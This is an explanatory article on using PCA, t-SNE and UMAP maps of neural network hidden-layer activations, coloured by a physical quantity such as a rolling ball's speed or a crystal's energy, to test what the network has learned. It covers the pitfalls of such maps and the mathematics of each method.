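# Testing whether a neural network has organised its inputs by a physical quantity, using low-dimensional maps of its hidden layers

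## What the test does and what a positive result could mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. It turns an input, such as a video clip or a description of a crystal, into an output, such as an estimate of the crystal's energy. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs come close to the correct ones on a set of examples. Scientists use such networks to predict quantities that are slow or expensive to measure, and many also want to know whether the network has learned any of the physics behind its predictions. A common way to check is to record the intermediate numbers the network computes for many inputs, compress them into a flat picture with one point per input, and colour each point by a physical property they already know. If the colours fall into patches or shade smoothly across the picture, researchers often conclude that the network has learned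 the property.

A low-dimensional map of a hidden layer takes only a few lines of code to make, but it is harder to interpret. "The network has organised its inputs by temperature" can mean at least four different things, and the map is direct evidence for only one of them.

### From a moving ball to a coloured map

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's numbers and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. For each input, a layer produces a fixed-length list of activations, called the activation vector. A vector of 1,024 numbers gives the coordinates of a point in a 1,024-dimensional space, and inputs with similar activation vectors lie close together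 in that space.

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) rendered 392 short clips of a single ball rolling in a straight line under an overhead camera. The clips covered eight directions and seven speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second, with seven starting points for each combination. They ran the clips through video encoders, which were neural networks trained to predict hidden parts of unlabelled videos. One of these encoders produces 1,024 numbers for each small region of a clip. Averaging these numbers over the regions gives one activation vector per clip, and the vectors together form a table of 392 rows and 1,024 columns.

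The 392 points lie in 1,024 dimensions, too many to plot directly, so dimensionality reduction replaces each point's 1,024 coordinates with two while preserving some chosen feature of the arrangement as well as it can. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the points spread out most, while t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear methods designed to keep each point's near neighbours close to it. The resulting scatter plot is the map. The last step, the overlay, colours each point by the speed of its ball, from dark for slow to bright for fast. If the map runs from dark at one end to bright at the other, the arrangement of the activation vectors follows speed. If dark and bright points are mixed throughout, the map shows no such arrangement.

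The projection places the points without using the speeds, which only set their colours, so a smooth colour gradient is evidence that the network's hidden activations vary with speed. But such a gradient is much less surprising if the network was trained to predict speed.

A second quantity, such as direction, can be overlaid on the same points, and a different layer gives a different map. Joseph and colleagues worked mainly with probes (small models trained to predict a quantity from frozen activation vectors) and found that the results depended heavily on the layer. Their probes could predict speed from the earliest layers, but could predict direction reliably only from about a third of the way through the network.

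### Four meanings of "organised by q"

Write q for the physical quantity. Someone who reports that a layer is organised by q might be claiming that q is:

- *recoverable*: some procedure, however complicated, can work out q from the activation vector;
- *linearly readable*: a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant gives q to a good approximation, q ≈ w·a + b, where a is the activation vector;
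- *geometrically organised*: inputs with similar q have activation vectors near one another, or q accounts for much of the variance among the vectors;
- *used*: the network's output depends on q, so that changing q and holding everything else fixed would change the output.

Neuroscientists have long recorded neural activity and asked what it represents, and versions of these distinctions are common in their field. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews that literature alongside computer science and philosophy. It distinguishes internal states that merely carry information from states that carry it in a usable format, and both from states that affect what the system does.

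Saying that a network "contains" a quantity, in the sense that the quantity can be recovered from its activations, is a very weak claim. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define a related property, encoding, as mutual information above zero between the activations and the quantity, which means only that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that standard transformer language models, under mild conditions on their components, almost surely give different activation vectors to different prompts. The vector therefore identifies the prompt, and anything the prompt determines can in principle be recovered from the vector. The proof covers randomly initialised networks as well as trained ones, so recoverability alone cannot show that the network learned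 anything in training. The proof does not cover video encoders or materials networks.

Linear readability requires more than the presence of information. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals carry the identity of the object in view but need a lot of further processing to extract it. A linear formula cannot do that processing, so when one can recover a quantity from a hidden layer, the network has already done most of the processing by that layer.

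A hidden layer can be organised by a quantity that has no effect on the network's output. Suppose a network has to report whether the ball starts in the upper or the lower half of the frame. Its last hidden layer holds two numbers, the ball's speed v and its starting height h, which vary independently. h is positive in the upper half, and the output is the sign of h. If we plot v against h and colour the points by speed, the colours form a perfect gradient. Speed is recoverable, linearly readable (it is the first number) and geometrically organised. But the output depends only on h, so changing the speed from 1 to 7 metres per second does not change it. Su and Zhang use this construction, with abstract variables in place of speed and height, to prove that a quantity can be exactly readable from a layer without affecting the output.

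If the layer holds v/1000 instead of v, speed can still be recovered exactly by multiplying by 1,000. But if the heights are spread evenly from −2 to 2 metres and the seven speeds occur equally often, v/1000 has a variance of 0.000004 and height has a variance of about 1.33. Speed then accounts for roughly three millionths of the total variance, down from 75 per cent. Each point's nearest neighbours are now clips with almost the same height but any speed, and the overlay looks like noise. A later layer could still make full use of speed by giving v/1000 a large weight. A network can therefore use a quantity without visibly organising its inputs by it, and the reverse is also possible.

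This happens in trained networks too. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same string of binary inputs. A linear formula could answer the easy question, while the hard one needed a highly nonlinear computation. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs. Its final step was linear, so both answers must have been linearly readable from the last hidden layer, and both determined the output. Yet the easy answer explained over 50 per cent of the variance in that layer, and the hard one only around 5 per cent. On a map of the leading principal components, the points clustered by the easy answer but showed no clear pattern by the hard one. Someone who coloured that map by the hard answer could wrongly conclude that the network had not learned it.

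A map can be organised by a quantity even if no linear formula recovers that quantity from the map's coordinates. Eight directions of motion placed in order around a circle all have the right neighbours, but no weighted sum of the circle's two coordinates gives the angle in degrees, because the angle jumps from 359 back to 0. Joseph and colleagues fitted the sine and cosine of the angle instead. They found direction-selective units arranged in a ring, but no such ring for speed, which does not wrap around.

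Inputs organised by a quantity may also lie along a gradient rather than in separate clusters. Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, studied two networks trained to predict energies, forces and stresses in materials. They call a property decodable if a trained probe can predict it, and geometrically organised if inputs with nearby raw activation vectors already tend to have similar values of it. Across 154,875 crystals and nine properties, predictions made only from a crystal's nearest neighbours often scored close to their main trained probe, but the crystals did not form distinct clusters by property. A reader looking for separate patches of colour on a map would probably miss this kind of organisation, and Stepurko and Laulainen used their own UMAP pictures only for visual inspection.

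An overlay directly tests only one of the four claims, geometric organisation. The map shows which activation vectors lie near one another or, in the case of PCA, the directions in which they vary most, and the colours show whether q follows that arrangement. An overlay can also give some support to recoverability, because if neighbours share a value of q, averaging over them recovers it. It gives almost no support to the claim that the network uses q, because the map contains no information about what later layers do with the vectors.

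Those later layers may not use them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the activations at the objects' positions, but replacing those activations did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the activations flipped the prediction, though probes recovered little about the count. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe a parallel in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system but only some of those parts predict how people categorise it. Establishing whether a network uses q requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the activations and checking the output.

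### How the practice reached the sciences

An early example from physics uses data from the Daya Bay experiment, which detects antineutrinos from nuclear reactors. Racah, Ko and colleagues (2016), in *Revealing Fundamental Physics from the Daya Bay Neutrino Experiment*, treated the charge recorded by a detector's 192 light sensors as an image of 8 by 24 pixels. Physicists had already sorted the events into five types: muons, "flashers" (sensors that emit light by themselves), the prompt and the delayed signal of an antineutrino, and everything else. The team trained one network to predict these labels and another, an autoencoder, to compress each image into ten numbers and reconstruct it, without using labels. For each network, they then made a t-SNE map of a hidden layer and marked the event types on it.

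The first map showed fairly distinct groups, which Racah and colleagues took as a sign that the network had learned informative features. But the network was trained to predict the event types, and a network that classifies events with high accuracy must separate the classes by its last hidden layer. The autoencoder's map is better evidence, because the autoencoder was trained without labels. In that map, muons formed a clearly separate cluster and delayed signals were fairly distinct from the other events. However, a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, which the team ran for comparison, also identified these two types best, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.996 and 0.954, compared with only about 0.8 for the other three. Some of the order in the map may therefore have come from the raw data.

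Computer scientists were drawing similar pictures. *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, 2017) cites five earlier papers with projections of hidden activations, the oldest a 2010 paper on music audio, and remarks that such projections mostly served as illustration. To learn something from them, Rauber and colleagues made t-SNE maps of 2,000 test images and measured how often a point's six nearest neighbours on the map belonged to its own class. For handwritten digits, the figure was already surprisingly high, at 83.78 per cent, in an untrained network with random weights, and it rose to 98.36 per cent after training.

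Rauber and colleagues' most useful finding came from photographs of house numbers. On the map, the points for each digit split into two clusters. Inspecting the images showed that one cluster held dark digits on light backgrounds and the other held light digits on dark backgrounds, a difference the labels did not record. When they filtered the images to remove this difference and retrained, the accuracy of the simpler of their two networks rose by almost four percentage points. The map had led to a hypothesis that a separate experiment supported. They also warned that projections can introduce misleading artefacts, and advised readers to check a projection's quality before trusting its patterns.

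By 2020 the method had become general advice. In *A Survey of Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, written for scientists who wanted to start using neural networks, Raghu and Schmidt (2020) argued that scientists care about underlying mechanisms as well as accurate predictions. To get from predictions to mechanisms, they recommended, among other tools, running PCA, t-SNE or UMAP on hidden activations. They reasoned that a network trained on a predictive task may implicitly learn important attributes of the data, which dimensionality reduction can then extract. They made this recommendation in three sentences and did not mention a control.

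A year later, Allotey, Butler and Thiyagalingam (2021), in *Entropy-based Active Learning of Graph Neural Network Surrogate Models for Materials Properties*, applied the idea to MEGNET, a network that represents a material as a graph of atoms and bonds. They trained it on 1,800 materials, extracted a 32-number activation vector for each one, and coloured the t-SNE map by formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. Materials with similar energies lay close together. But formation energy was also what the network was trained to predict, and the map showed only training materials, so any network that had fitted its data would be expected to show a gradient. The team concluded only that the vectors held enough information for a second model to predict formation energy. They then built that model and tested it on 1,460 materials it had not trained on. Its average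 error was 0.0277 electronvolts per atom, which is much stronger evidence for their conclusion than the map.

More recent papers differ in how much they conclude from the maps. *Neural network impurity solver for real-frequency dynamical mean-field theory* (2025) describes a network that replaces a computationally demanding step in calculating how strongly interacting electrons behave. Its UMAP map separates metals from insulators and splits the samples into three regions according to how many electrons they hold. The paper concludes that the network has "internalized the essential physics". The clusters are good evidence of geometric organisation, but the phrase also suggests that the network uses this organisation, which the map cannot show. *Optimizing Deep Learning Photometric Redshifts for the Roman Space Telescope with HST/CANDELS* (2026) addresses the narrower question of how effectively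 its 128-number vectors encode redshift, magnitude and colour. It colours UMAP maps of the vectors, for about 20,000 labelled examples, by each of these quantities.

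## Choosing the inputs, the layer and the quantity

Before drawing a map, a researcher has to choose which inputs to run, which layer to record, how to turn that layer's activations into one vector per input, how to measure distance between vectors, and which physical quantity to colour the points by. Any of these choices can create or hide a colour gradient in the map of the same network.

### Inputs

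The inputs should be held out from training. A large network can memorise its training examples, so two of them may lie close together only because the network has learned the same answer for both. Near-duplicates of training examples can cause the same problem, so frames from one video, or slight variants of one crystal, should all go in either the training set or the held-out set.

The inputs also need to cover a wide range of q. In the earlier example, the layer holds only a ball's speed and its starting height. With speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second, speed accounts for 75 per cent of the variance. If someone keeps only the clips at 3, 4 and 5 metres per second, the variance of speed drops from 4 to 0.67 and its share of the total drops to 33 per cent, so height dominates the map.

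In a simulator, a researcher can vary q while holding all other factors fixed, as Joseph and colleagues did with the ball's motion in their rolling-ball clips. If every speed occurs equally often in every direction, speed is uncorrelated with direction. But no such design can separate q from something that q determines. In clips of equal length, a faster ball travels farther, so an overlay of distance travelled would look just like an overlay of speed. Separating the two would require clips in which the ball moves for different lengths of time.

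Another option is to use matched pairs. Joseph and colleagues also used simulated videos in which each physically possible event has an impossible twin, such as one where an object vanishes. The twins differ only at a single frame, so a network cannot tell them apart by colour or texture. Researchers cannot set the properties of real crystals or galaxies one at a time, but they can look for a subset in which q and its main rival are nearly uncorrelated, or correct for the rival statistically.

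Simulated inputs may be so unlike the training data that the network responds to them abnormally. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2025, *Manifolds and Modules*) checked for this in a network that predicts the activity of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex from the video the mouse is watching. Their test inputs were drifting stripes and fields of moving dots or lines. They compared the resulting activations with those from 100 seconds of natural video and found similar magnitudes in every layer they examined. However, activations of normal size could still be arranged abnormally.

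### Layers

If a network is accurate and its final step is linear, its target must be linearly readable from the last hidden layer. A quantity that correlates with the target will tend to show up there too, even if the network computes nothing specific to it. Information that does not help the output may fade before the last layer. When Joseph and colleagues trained probes to tell possible events from impossible ones, the probes did best in the middle third of the network and worse towards the output.

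Early layers mostly reflect the input. Each activation in the first layer is a simple function of a small patch of the image, so the layer groups inputs that look alike. If q is obvious in the raw data, as brightness is in a photograph, the first layer's activations will vary with it whether or not the network has been trained.

Bertram and colleagues recorded the whole sequence of layers in the visual cortex model. Its encoder is a stack of convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. A recurrent stage follows, which carries information from one frame to the next, and then a readout stage fitted separately to each mouse. The team showed the network 88 sequences, made up of 11 patterns each moving in eight directions. They then predicted each sequence's pattern from its three nearest neighbours among the other 87. Random guessing would be right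 about 9 per cent of the time. The full set of scores appears in the team's follow-up, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*

| Stage of the network | 3-nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|
| Encoder layer 1 | 0.41 |
| Encoder layer 2 | 0.66 |
| Encoder layer 4 | 0.58 |
| Encoder layer 5 | 0.52 |
| Encoder layer 7 | 0.53 |
| Encoder layer 8 | 0.61 |
| Recurrent stage | 0.73 |
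| Recurrent stage, after its output convolution | 0.64 |
| Readout | 0.63 |
| Output | 0.67 |

The scores jump at layer 2, fall in the middle of the encoder and peak at the recurrent stage, so someone who mapped only layer 5 or only the output would get a different impression of the network. The peak is informative because the network was trained to predict the neurons' activity and was never given the pattern names. Bertram and colleagues suggest that the stages after the peak mainly fit the recordings from individual mice.

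With 88 sequences, the difference between scores of 0.63 and 0.64 is one sequence, while the rise from layer 8 to the recurrent stage is ten. The scores for all layers are also somewhat inflated, because the team averaged each layer's activations over many different time windows and reported the best result. Comparisons between layers are therefore more reliable than any single score.

A linear classifier ranks some of the stages differently from the nearest-neighbour score. It scored 0.62 on layer 2, 0.74 on layer 8, 0.88 on the readout and 0.77 on the output. The nearest-neighbour score rose by four points from readout to output, where the linear score fell. The "best organised" layer therefore depends on whether the claim is about linear readability or about which inputs lie close together.

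If researchers map every layer, it is better to show all the maps, or to choose a layer using half of the inputs and draw the published map from the other half. This guards against the temptation to publish only the most attractive map.

### From a layer to one vector

Most layers produce a grid of numbers, but a map needs one list of numbers for each input. A convolutional layer with 64 filters and a 28 by 28 grid produces 50,176 numbers for one image. A transformer divides its input into pieces called tokens, such as patches of a video, and computes a separate vector for each. Researchers can also record at several points within a transformer layer. Joseph and colleagues used the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result.

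The simplest method, flattening, writes the whole grid out as one long vector. Averaging over positions (mean pooling) leaves one number per filter, or a single token-sized vector in a transformer. For example, a filter might give 1 where the ball is and 0 elsewhere, along a row of four positions. A ball at the far left gives (1, 0, 0, 0), a ball one step to the right gives (0, 1, 0, 0), and a ball at the far right gives (0, 0, 0, 1). The average is 0.25 in all three cases, so averaging loses the position. Flattening keeps it, but any two of these vectors are √2 apart, so the first is as far from the second as from the third. A map of the flattened vectors would therefore have no left-to-right gradient.

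A third method takes the vector at one position. This works well if the network collects information there, as some transformers do in a special summary token. In an early convolutional layer, one position covers only a small part of the image, so a ball elsewhere doesn't affect its vector. Joseph and colleagues mostly averaged over positions, but they also trained probes that kept the patches separate, because averaging can hide spatial and temporal structure.

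Averaging over time can hide just as much structure. For their standard map, Bertram and colleagues averaged each unit's activity over the whole clip and applied PCA to 48 sequences (six patterns in eight directions). The resulting map of the first encoder layer mixed the patterns together. When they instead plotted each time step as a separate point and connected the points in each sequence, periodic patterns such as the drifting stripes formed loops.

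When stripes drift at a steady speed, the image repeats each time they move by one period, so the activations trace a closed loop. In the simplest case, the activation vector at time t is (r cos t, r sin t), which traces a circle of radius r. Its average over a full cycle is (0, 0) for any radius and either direction around the circle. Two patterns with loops of different sizes would therefore land on the same point of the averaged map, as would the same stripes moving left and right.

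The first layer was also less disordered than it looks on its averaged map. Its nearest-neighbour score, which like the map came from time-averaged activations, was 0.41, more than four times chance. The three components on the map held only 48 per cent of the variance.

However, the loops are weak evidence of learning. Bertram and colleagues think the loops probably arise because a convolutional layer responds to a shifted pattern with a shifted copy of the same response. If so, an untrained network with the same architecture should produce loops too.

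The choice of positions can matter even without averaging. Bertram and colleagues sampled 2,000 units per layer, favouring active ones, and in encoder layer 8 they found a group that responded strongly to every pattern. These units made all the trajectories surge in the same way at the start of the clip. The team traced them to padding, the filler values that a convolutional layer uses beyond the edge of the image. When they sampled only from the central region, the surge disappeared. They kept the edge units in their main analysis because the network has them in normal operation, which is reasonable if the aim is to describe the network. Someone testing for a particular q should make the map with and without the edge units.

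### Scaling and distance

Activations in the same layer can differ greatly in size, and the large ones dominate any distance computed from them. To prevent this, the researcher standardises each activation by subtracting its mean over the inputs and dividing by its standard deviation, so that every activation has a variance of 1. In the earlier example where the layer held v/1000 in place of speed, speed accounted for about three millionths of the variance and was invisible on the map, but after standardisation it accounts for half.

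Standardisation also enlarges activations that hardly vary and contain mostly noise, so a layer with 20 informative activations and 1,000 nearly constant ones may look better organised without it. Neither the standardised nor the unstandardised version is the correct one, since the next layer applies its own weights to the activations. If a gradient appears in only one version, the researcher should say so.

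The usual measures of distance are Euclidean distance, the straight-line length ‖a − b‖, and cosine distance, 1 − a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖), which depends only on the angle between the vectors. They can disagree about which point is nearest. Take an input with activation vector (1, 1) and two candidate neighbours, (4, 4) and (1, 0):

| Candidate | Euclidean distance from (1, 1) | Cosine distance from (1, 1) |
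|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 4.24 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.29 |

The nearest neighbour of (1, 1) is (1, 0) by Euclidean distance but (4, 4) by cosine distance, because (4, 4) has the same pattern of activation at four times the strength. Cosine distance ignores overall strength, which is useful if strength reflects something irrelevant, such as the contrast of the image, but discards information about the physical quantity q if the layer represents q by strength.

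Cosine distance also depends on where the origin is, and standardisation moves the origin. The mean of the three vectors above is (2, 1.67). After we subtract it from each vector, the cosine distance from (1, 1) to (4, 4) becomes 1.96 and the distance to (1, 0) becomes 0.10, so the ranking reverses. Readers of a paper that reports cosine distance therefore need to know whether the activations were centred.

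### The quantity and its rivals

The type of quantity determines which colours to use. A continuous quantity such as energy needs a colour scale that runs steadily from dark to light. If its values span several orders of magnitude, the scale usually needs to be logarithmic, or a few extreme values will take up most of the colours. Categories such as crystal type need distinct colours with no implied order.

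Angles need a cyclic colour scale, which ends on the colour it started with. On a dark-to-light scale, 359 degrees is nearly white and 1 degree is nearly black, so a perfect ring of directions would seem to have a sharp break.

The period matters too. Stripes moving left and stripes moving right have opposite directions but the same orientation, because orientation repeats every 180 degrees. Bertram and colleagues measured the two separately in single units. With r(θ) as a unit's mean response to motion at angle θ, their follow-up defines

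- direction selectivity = |Σ r(θ)e^{iθ}| / Σ r(θ)
- orientation selectivity = |Σ r(θ)e^{2iθ}| / Σ r(θ)

A unit that responds equally to 0 and 180 degrees and to nothing else scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Doubling the angle makes the two opposite directions count as the same. Applying the cyclic colour scale to 2θ likewise colours an overlay by orientation.

The same physical fact can also be expressed in different numbers, as when motion is given either as speed and direction or as horizontal and vertical velocity. Joseph and colleagues could predict speed from the earliest layers using probes, but the velocity components, which mix speed with direction, became much easier to predict deeper in the network. Someone who coloured a map of an early layer by horizontal velocity alone might wrongly conclude that the layer held little information about motion.

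Outside a simulator, q comes with measurement error, which limits how orderly any overlay can look. Suppose the true temperatures of a set of samples have a standard deviation of 10 kelvin, and the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 5 kelvin and are independent of everything else. The measured temperatures then have a variance of 100 + 25 = 125, so even a layer that held the true temperature exactly could account for only 80 per cent of that variance. Errors that depend on the input are worse, because they can make the overlay look better than it should. For example, if someone estimated q from the same images that the network receives, the network may reproduce the mistakes along with the quantity.

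Finally, the researcher should write down the hypothesis before looking at any map. With ten layers, three ways of making a vector, two scalings, two distances and five candidate quantities, there are 600 possible maps. If one in twenty looked orderly by chance, 30 maps would seem convincing. A usable hypothesis names the choices and the expected pattern, such as "In the middle third of the network, with averaged and standardised activations and Euclidean distance, held-out clips will lie in order of speed, more clearly than in order of starting height or mean brightness."

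The rivals in that sentence should include simple properties of the input as well as physical ones. For example, colouring the map by mean brightness would have been a quick way to look for the split between light and dark backgrounds that Rauber and colleagues found by inspecting images.

A good rival explanation also predicts a different result. Joseph and colleagues found that motion direction and the difference between possible and impossible events became readable at about the same depth. One explanation was that most information becomes readable there, whatever the task. If so, object counting and video classification should have shown a similar jump in readability, but the same probes found none. They did find one for detecting shuffled video frames, a task that does depend on the order of events.

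Exploration without a hypothesis is still useful, provided the researcher tests any findings on new inputs. Some tuning is hard to avoid even in careful work. Bertram and colleagues shrank all their patterns to 0.7 of the original size because that made them easiest to distinguish across the network's layers. Their follow-up adds a geometrical reason, which is that the screen was 25 centimetres from the mouse in the original experiments, while the network's training data came from a screen at 15 centimetres. The adjustment is defensible, but they chose it using the same kind of result they went on to report, so testing new patterns at that size would give a fairer estimate of how well each layer separates them.

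## How PCA, t-SNE and UMAP turn activations into a map

PCA, t-SNE and UMAP each take a table of activations, with one row per input and one column per activation, and replace every row with two coordinates. They calculate those coordinates differently, so one table can produce three quite different maps.

### PCA

PCA takes four steps:

1. Subtract each column's mean, which centres the cloud of points on zero.
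2. Compute the covariance matrix C = AᵀA/(n − 1), where A is the centred table and n is the number of inputs. The entry in row j and column k measures how strongly activations j and k rise and fall together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the directions u for which Cu = λu. They are at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the points along its direction.
4. Sort the directions by eigenvalue and keep the first two, u₁ and u₂. An input with centred activation vector a goes to the point (u₁·a, u₂·a).

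A component's share of the variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. For example, if a layer has two activations, each with a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their eigenvalues are 9 and 1, so the first component holds 90 per cent of the variance. If both activations rise with a ball's speed, the first component will follow the speed, and the second will measure the difference between the two activations.

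Each axis of a PCA map is a weighted sum of activations. If an overlay's colours change evenly in a straight line across the map, whatever the direction, then some weighted sum of the activations approximately gives q, so q is linearly readable. A gradient on a t-SNE or UMAP map does not support that conclusion.

Distances on a PCA map can be shorter than the true distances but never longer, so groups that are far apart on the map are far apart in the data, but groups that overlap may separate along a later component. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) drew a PCA map of 3,450 human genotypes. The first two components held only 5.8 per cent of the variance, and one group that overlapped with others on the map separated from them along the third. For 23,800 cells from mouse brains, the first two components held 49.1 per cent.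 De Bodt and colleagues recommend printing each component's share of the variance on its axis and plotting both axes to the same scale.

PCA produces a formula that can also be applied to new inputs. A researcher can compute the directions from half of the inputs, project the other half onto them and check whether the gradient is still there.

### t-SNE

t-SNE works from the distances between activation vectors. van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, turn these distances into probabilities. For an input i and another input j,

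p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

Here d(i,j) is the distance between the activation vectors of inputs i and j, σᵢ is the width of a bell curve centred on i, and the sum runs over every input except i. Inputs close to i get most of the probability, and distant inputs get almost none.

Suppose i has just three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and the width is 1. The heights of the curve are e^(−1/2) = 0.607, e^(−4/2) = 0.135 and e^(−9/2) = 0.011, which add up to 0.753. Dividing each height by that sum gives the probabilities. With a width of 2, the same neighbours share the probability much more evenly:

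| Distance from i | Height, σ = 1 | Probability, σ = 1 | Height, σ = 2 | Probability, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.81 | 0.882 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.18 | 0.607 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.01 | 0.325 | 0.18 |

The user sets the widths indirectly by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count. Perplexity equals 2^H, where H = −Σ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of the probabilities. Three equally probable neighbours give a perplexity of 3, and a single certain neighbour gives 1. In the example, a width of 1 gives a perplexity of 1.72 and a width of 2 gives 2.79. If the user chooses a perplexity of 2, the software searches for the width that produces it, which is about 1.16.

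The software repeats this search for every input, so each one gets its own width. If the three neighbours were at distances 2, 4 and 6 instead, the search would double the width and return the same probabilities. A t-SNE map therefore shows little about how densely the activation vectors are packed.

Next, the software averages the two directions, p(i,j) = [p(j|i) + p(i|j)] / 2n, and gives every input a starting position on the map. It measures similarity on the map with a different curve:

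m(i,j) = (1 + D(i,j)²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + D(k,l)²)⁻¹

D is distance on the map, and the sum covers all pairs of different points. (Most texts write q for this similarity, but here q is the physical quantity.) The curve is a Student-t distribution with one degree of freedom, which falls off much more slowly than a bell curve. Before division by the sum, a similarity of 0.01 corresponds to a map distance of about 10, compared with 2.1 for the bell curve exp(−D²).

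The Student-t curve's slower fall makes up for the lack of room in two dimensions. Doubling a radius multiplies the enclosed volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions but the enclosed area by only 4 on a flat map, so moderately distant points don't fit at their true distances. An earlier version of the method used bell curves in both spaces, and these points crowded together in the middle of the map. The Student-t curve lets them lie much farther out.

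The software then moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(i,j) log[p(i,j)/m(i,j)], which measures the mismatch between the two sets of similarities. This makes t-SNE much better at keeping neighbours together than at keeping dissimilar points apart. A pair with p = 0.1 and m = 0.01, which are close neighbours drawn far apart, adds 0.23 to the sum. A pair with p = 0.01 and m = 0.1, which are dissimilar points drawn close together, adds −0.02. This second error is penalised only indirectly, because all the m values must add up to 1 and a larger m for one pair leaves less for the others.

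At each step, pairs with p greater than m move closer and pairs with p less than m move apart. For the first few hundred steps, the software usually multiplies every p by a constant, often 12. During this phase, called early exaggeration, attraction dominates and neighbours gather into tight clumps that can still move past one another. Without this phase, two halves of a cluster could get stuck on opposite sides of the map. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, cite a proof that early exaggeration is asymptotically equivalent to spectral clustering, a standard way of dividing a graph into groups. Their own proofs concern how the finished map can mislead.

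Perplexities from 5 to 50 are typical, and van der Maaten and Hinton found that the exact value mattered little. Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, agree about typical values but found that much larger ones change the map. With 23,822 mouse brain cells, raising the perplexity from 30 to 238, or 1 per cent of the sample size, pulled related cell types together and blurred the fine detail. They recommend combining a perplexity of 30 with one equal to 1 per cent of the sample size when the second is far above 30. They also set the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, to one-twelfth of the sample size whenever that exceeds the usual default of 200.

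### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but the computation itself consists of building a graph and then drawing it. For each input i, the software finds the k nearest neighbours, where k is the setting called n_neighbors. It then gives the link from i to each neighbour j a weight:

w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(i,j) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

ρᵢ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, and the software chooses σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. With the same three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, ρᵢ is 1 and the weights must add up to log₂ 3 = 1.58. The solution is σᵢ = 1.13, which gives weights of 1, 0.41 and 0.17.

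The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, so an isolated input is linked to the rest as strongly as one in a dense region. This removes much of the information about density, as in t-SNE. The two directions of a link may have different weights, a and b, which the software combines as a + b − ab, so two weights of 0.5 become 0.75.

To draw the graph, UMAP measures closeness on the map as v(i,j) = 1/(1 + αD(i,j)^(2β)). The software picks α and β so that v stays near 1 up to a distance called min_dist and falls off beyond it. The stated objective is the cross-entropy between the weights and the closeness values:

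−Σ [w log v + (1 − w) log(1 − v)]

The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart.

Ten thousand inputs make about 50 million pairs, so UMAP samples them. On each pass, it selects each link with a probability equal to the link's weight and pulls the two points it joins closer together. It then picks a few other points at random, five by default, and pushes one end of the link away from them. These movements shrink to zero over the run.

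This shortcut changes what UMAP optimises. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) shows that the sampling keeps the attraction at its intended strength but drastically weakens the repulsion. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) estimates that the repulsion falls to about m log(k)/n of its stated strength, where m is the number of random points per pull. For n = 10,000 inputs, k = 15 neighbours and m = 5, that is about 0.002. The full repulsion would be too strong to draw a good map, so the shortcut helps in practice, but it also means that distances on the map do not reproduce the graph's weights. de Bodt and colleagues note that attraction is stronger in UMAP than in t-SNE, which makes UMAP's clusters more compact. Some of the white space between UMAP clusters therefore comes from the algorithm.

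A small n_neighbors shows fine detail but tends to break the map into pieces, while a large one shows the broad layout but averages the detail away. When McInnes and colleagues ran UMAP on random points spread evenly through a cube, UMAP produced apparent structure at low settings even though the data had none. They also advise care with fewer than 500 inputs, because the approximations that make UMAP fast can give poor maps of small samples. The 392 rolling-ball clips fall below that number.

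The UMAP paper describes min_dist as an essentially aesthetic setting. A low value packs similar points tightly, and a higher one spreads them out so that the colours of an overlay are easier to see.

### What each map can show

| | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axes | Weighted sums of activations, in order of variance | No meaning | No meaning |
| Near neighbours | Unreliable if the two components hold little variance | The most reliable feature | The most reliable feature |
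| Distances between groups | The true distance is at least as large | Not interpretable | Not interpretable |
| Density | Partly visible | Mostly lost | Mostly lost |
| Best suited to | Smooth gradients and linear readability | Small, distinct clusters | Larger clusters, or maps with more than three dimensions |

t-SNE preserves neighbours better than PCA, but even t-SNE can lose most of them. In a synthetic test with 15,500 points in 50 dimensions, Kobak and Berens found that t-SNE kept 13 per cent of each point's ten nearest neighbours, while PCA kept almost none.

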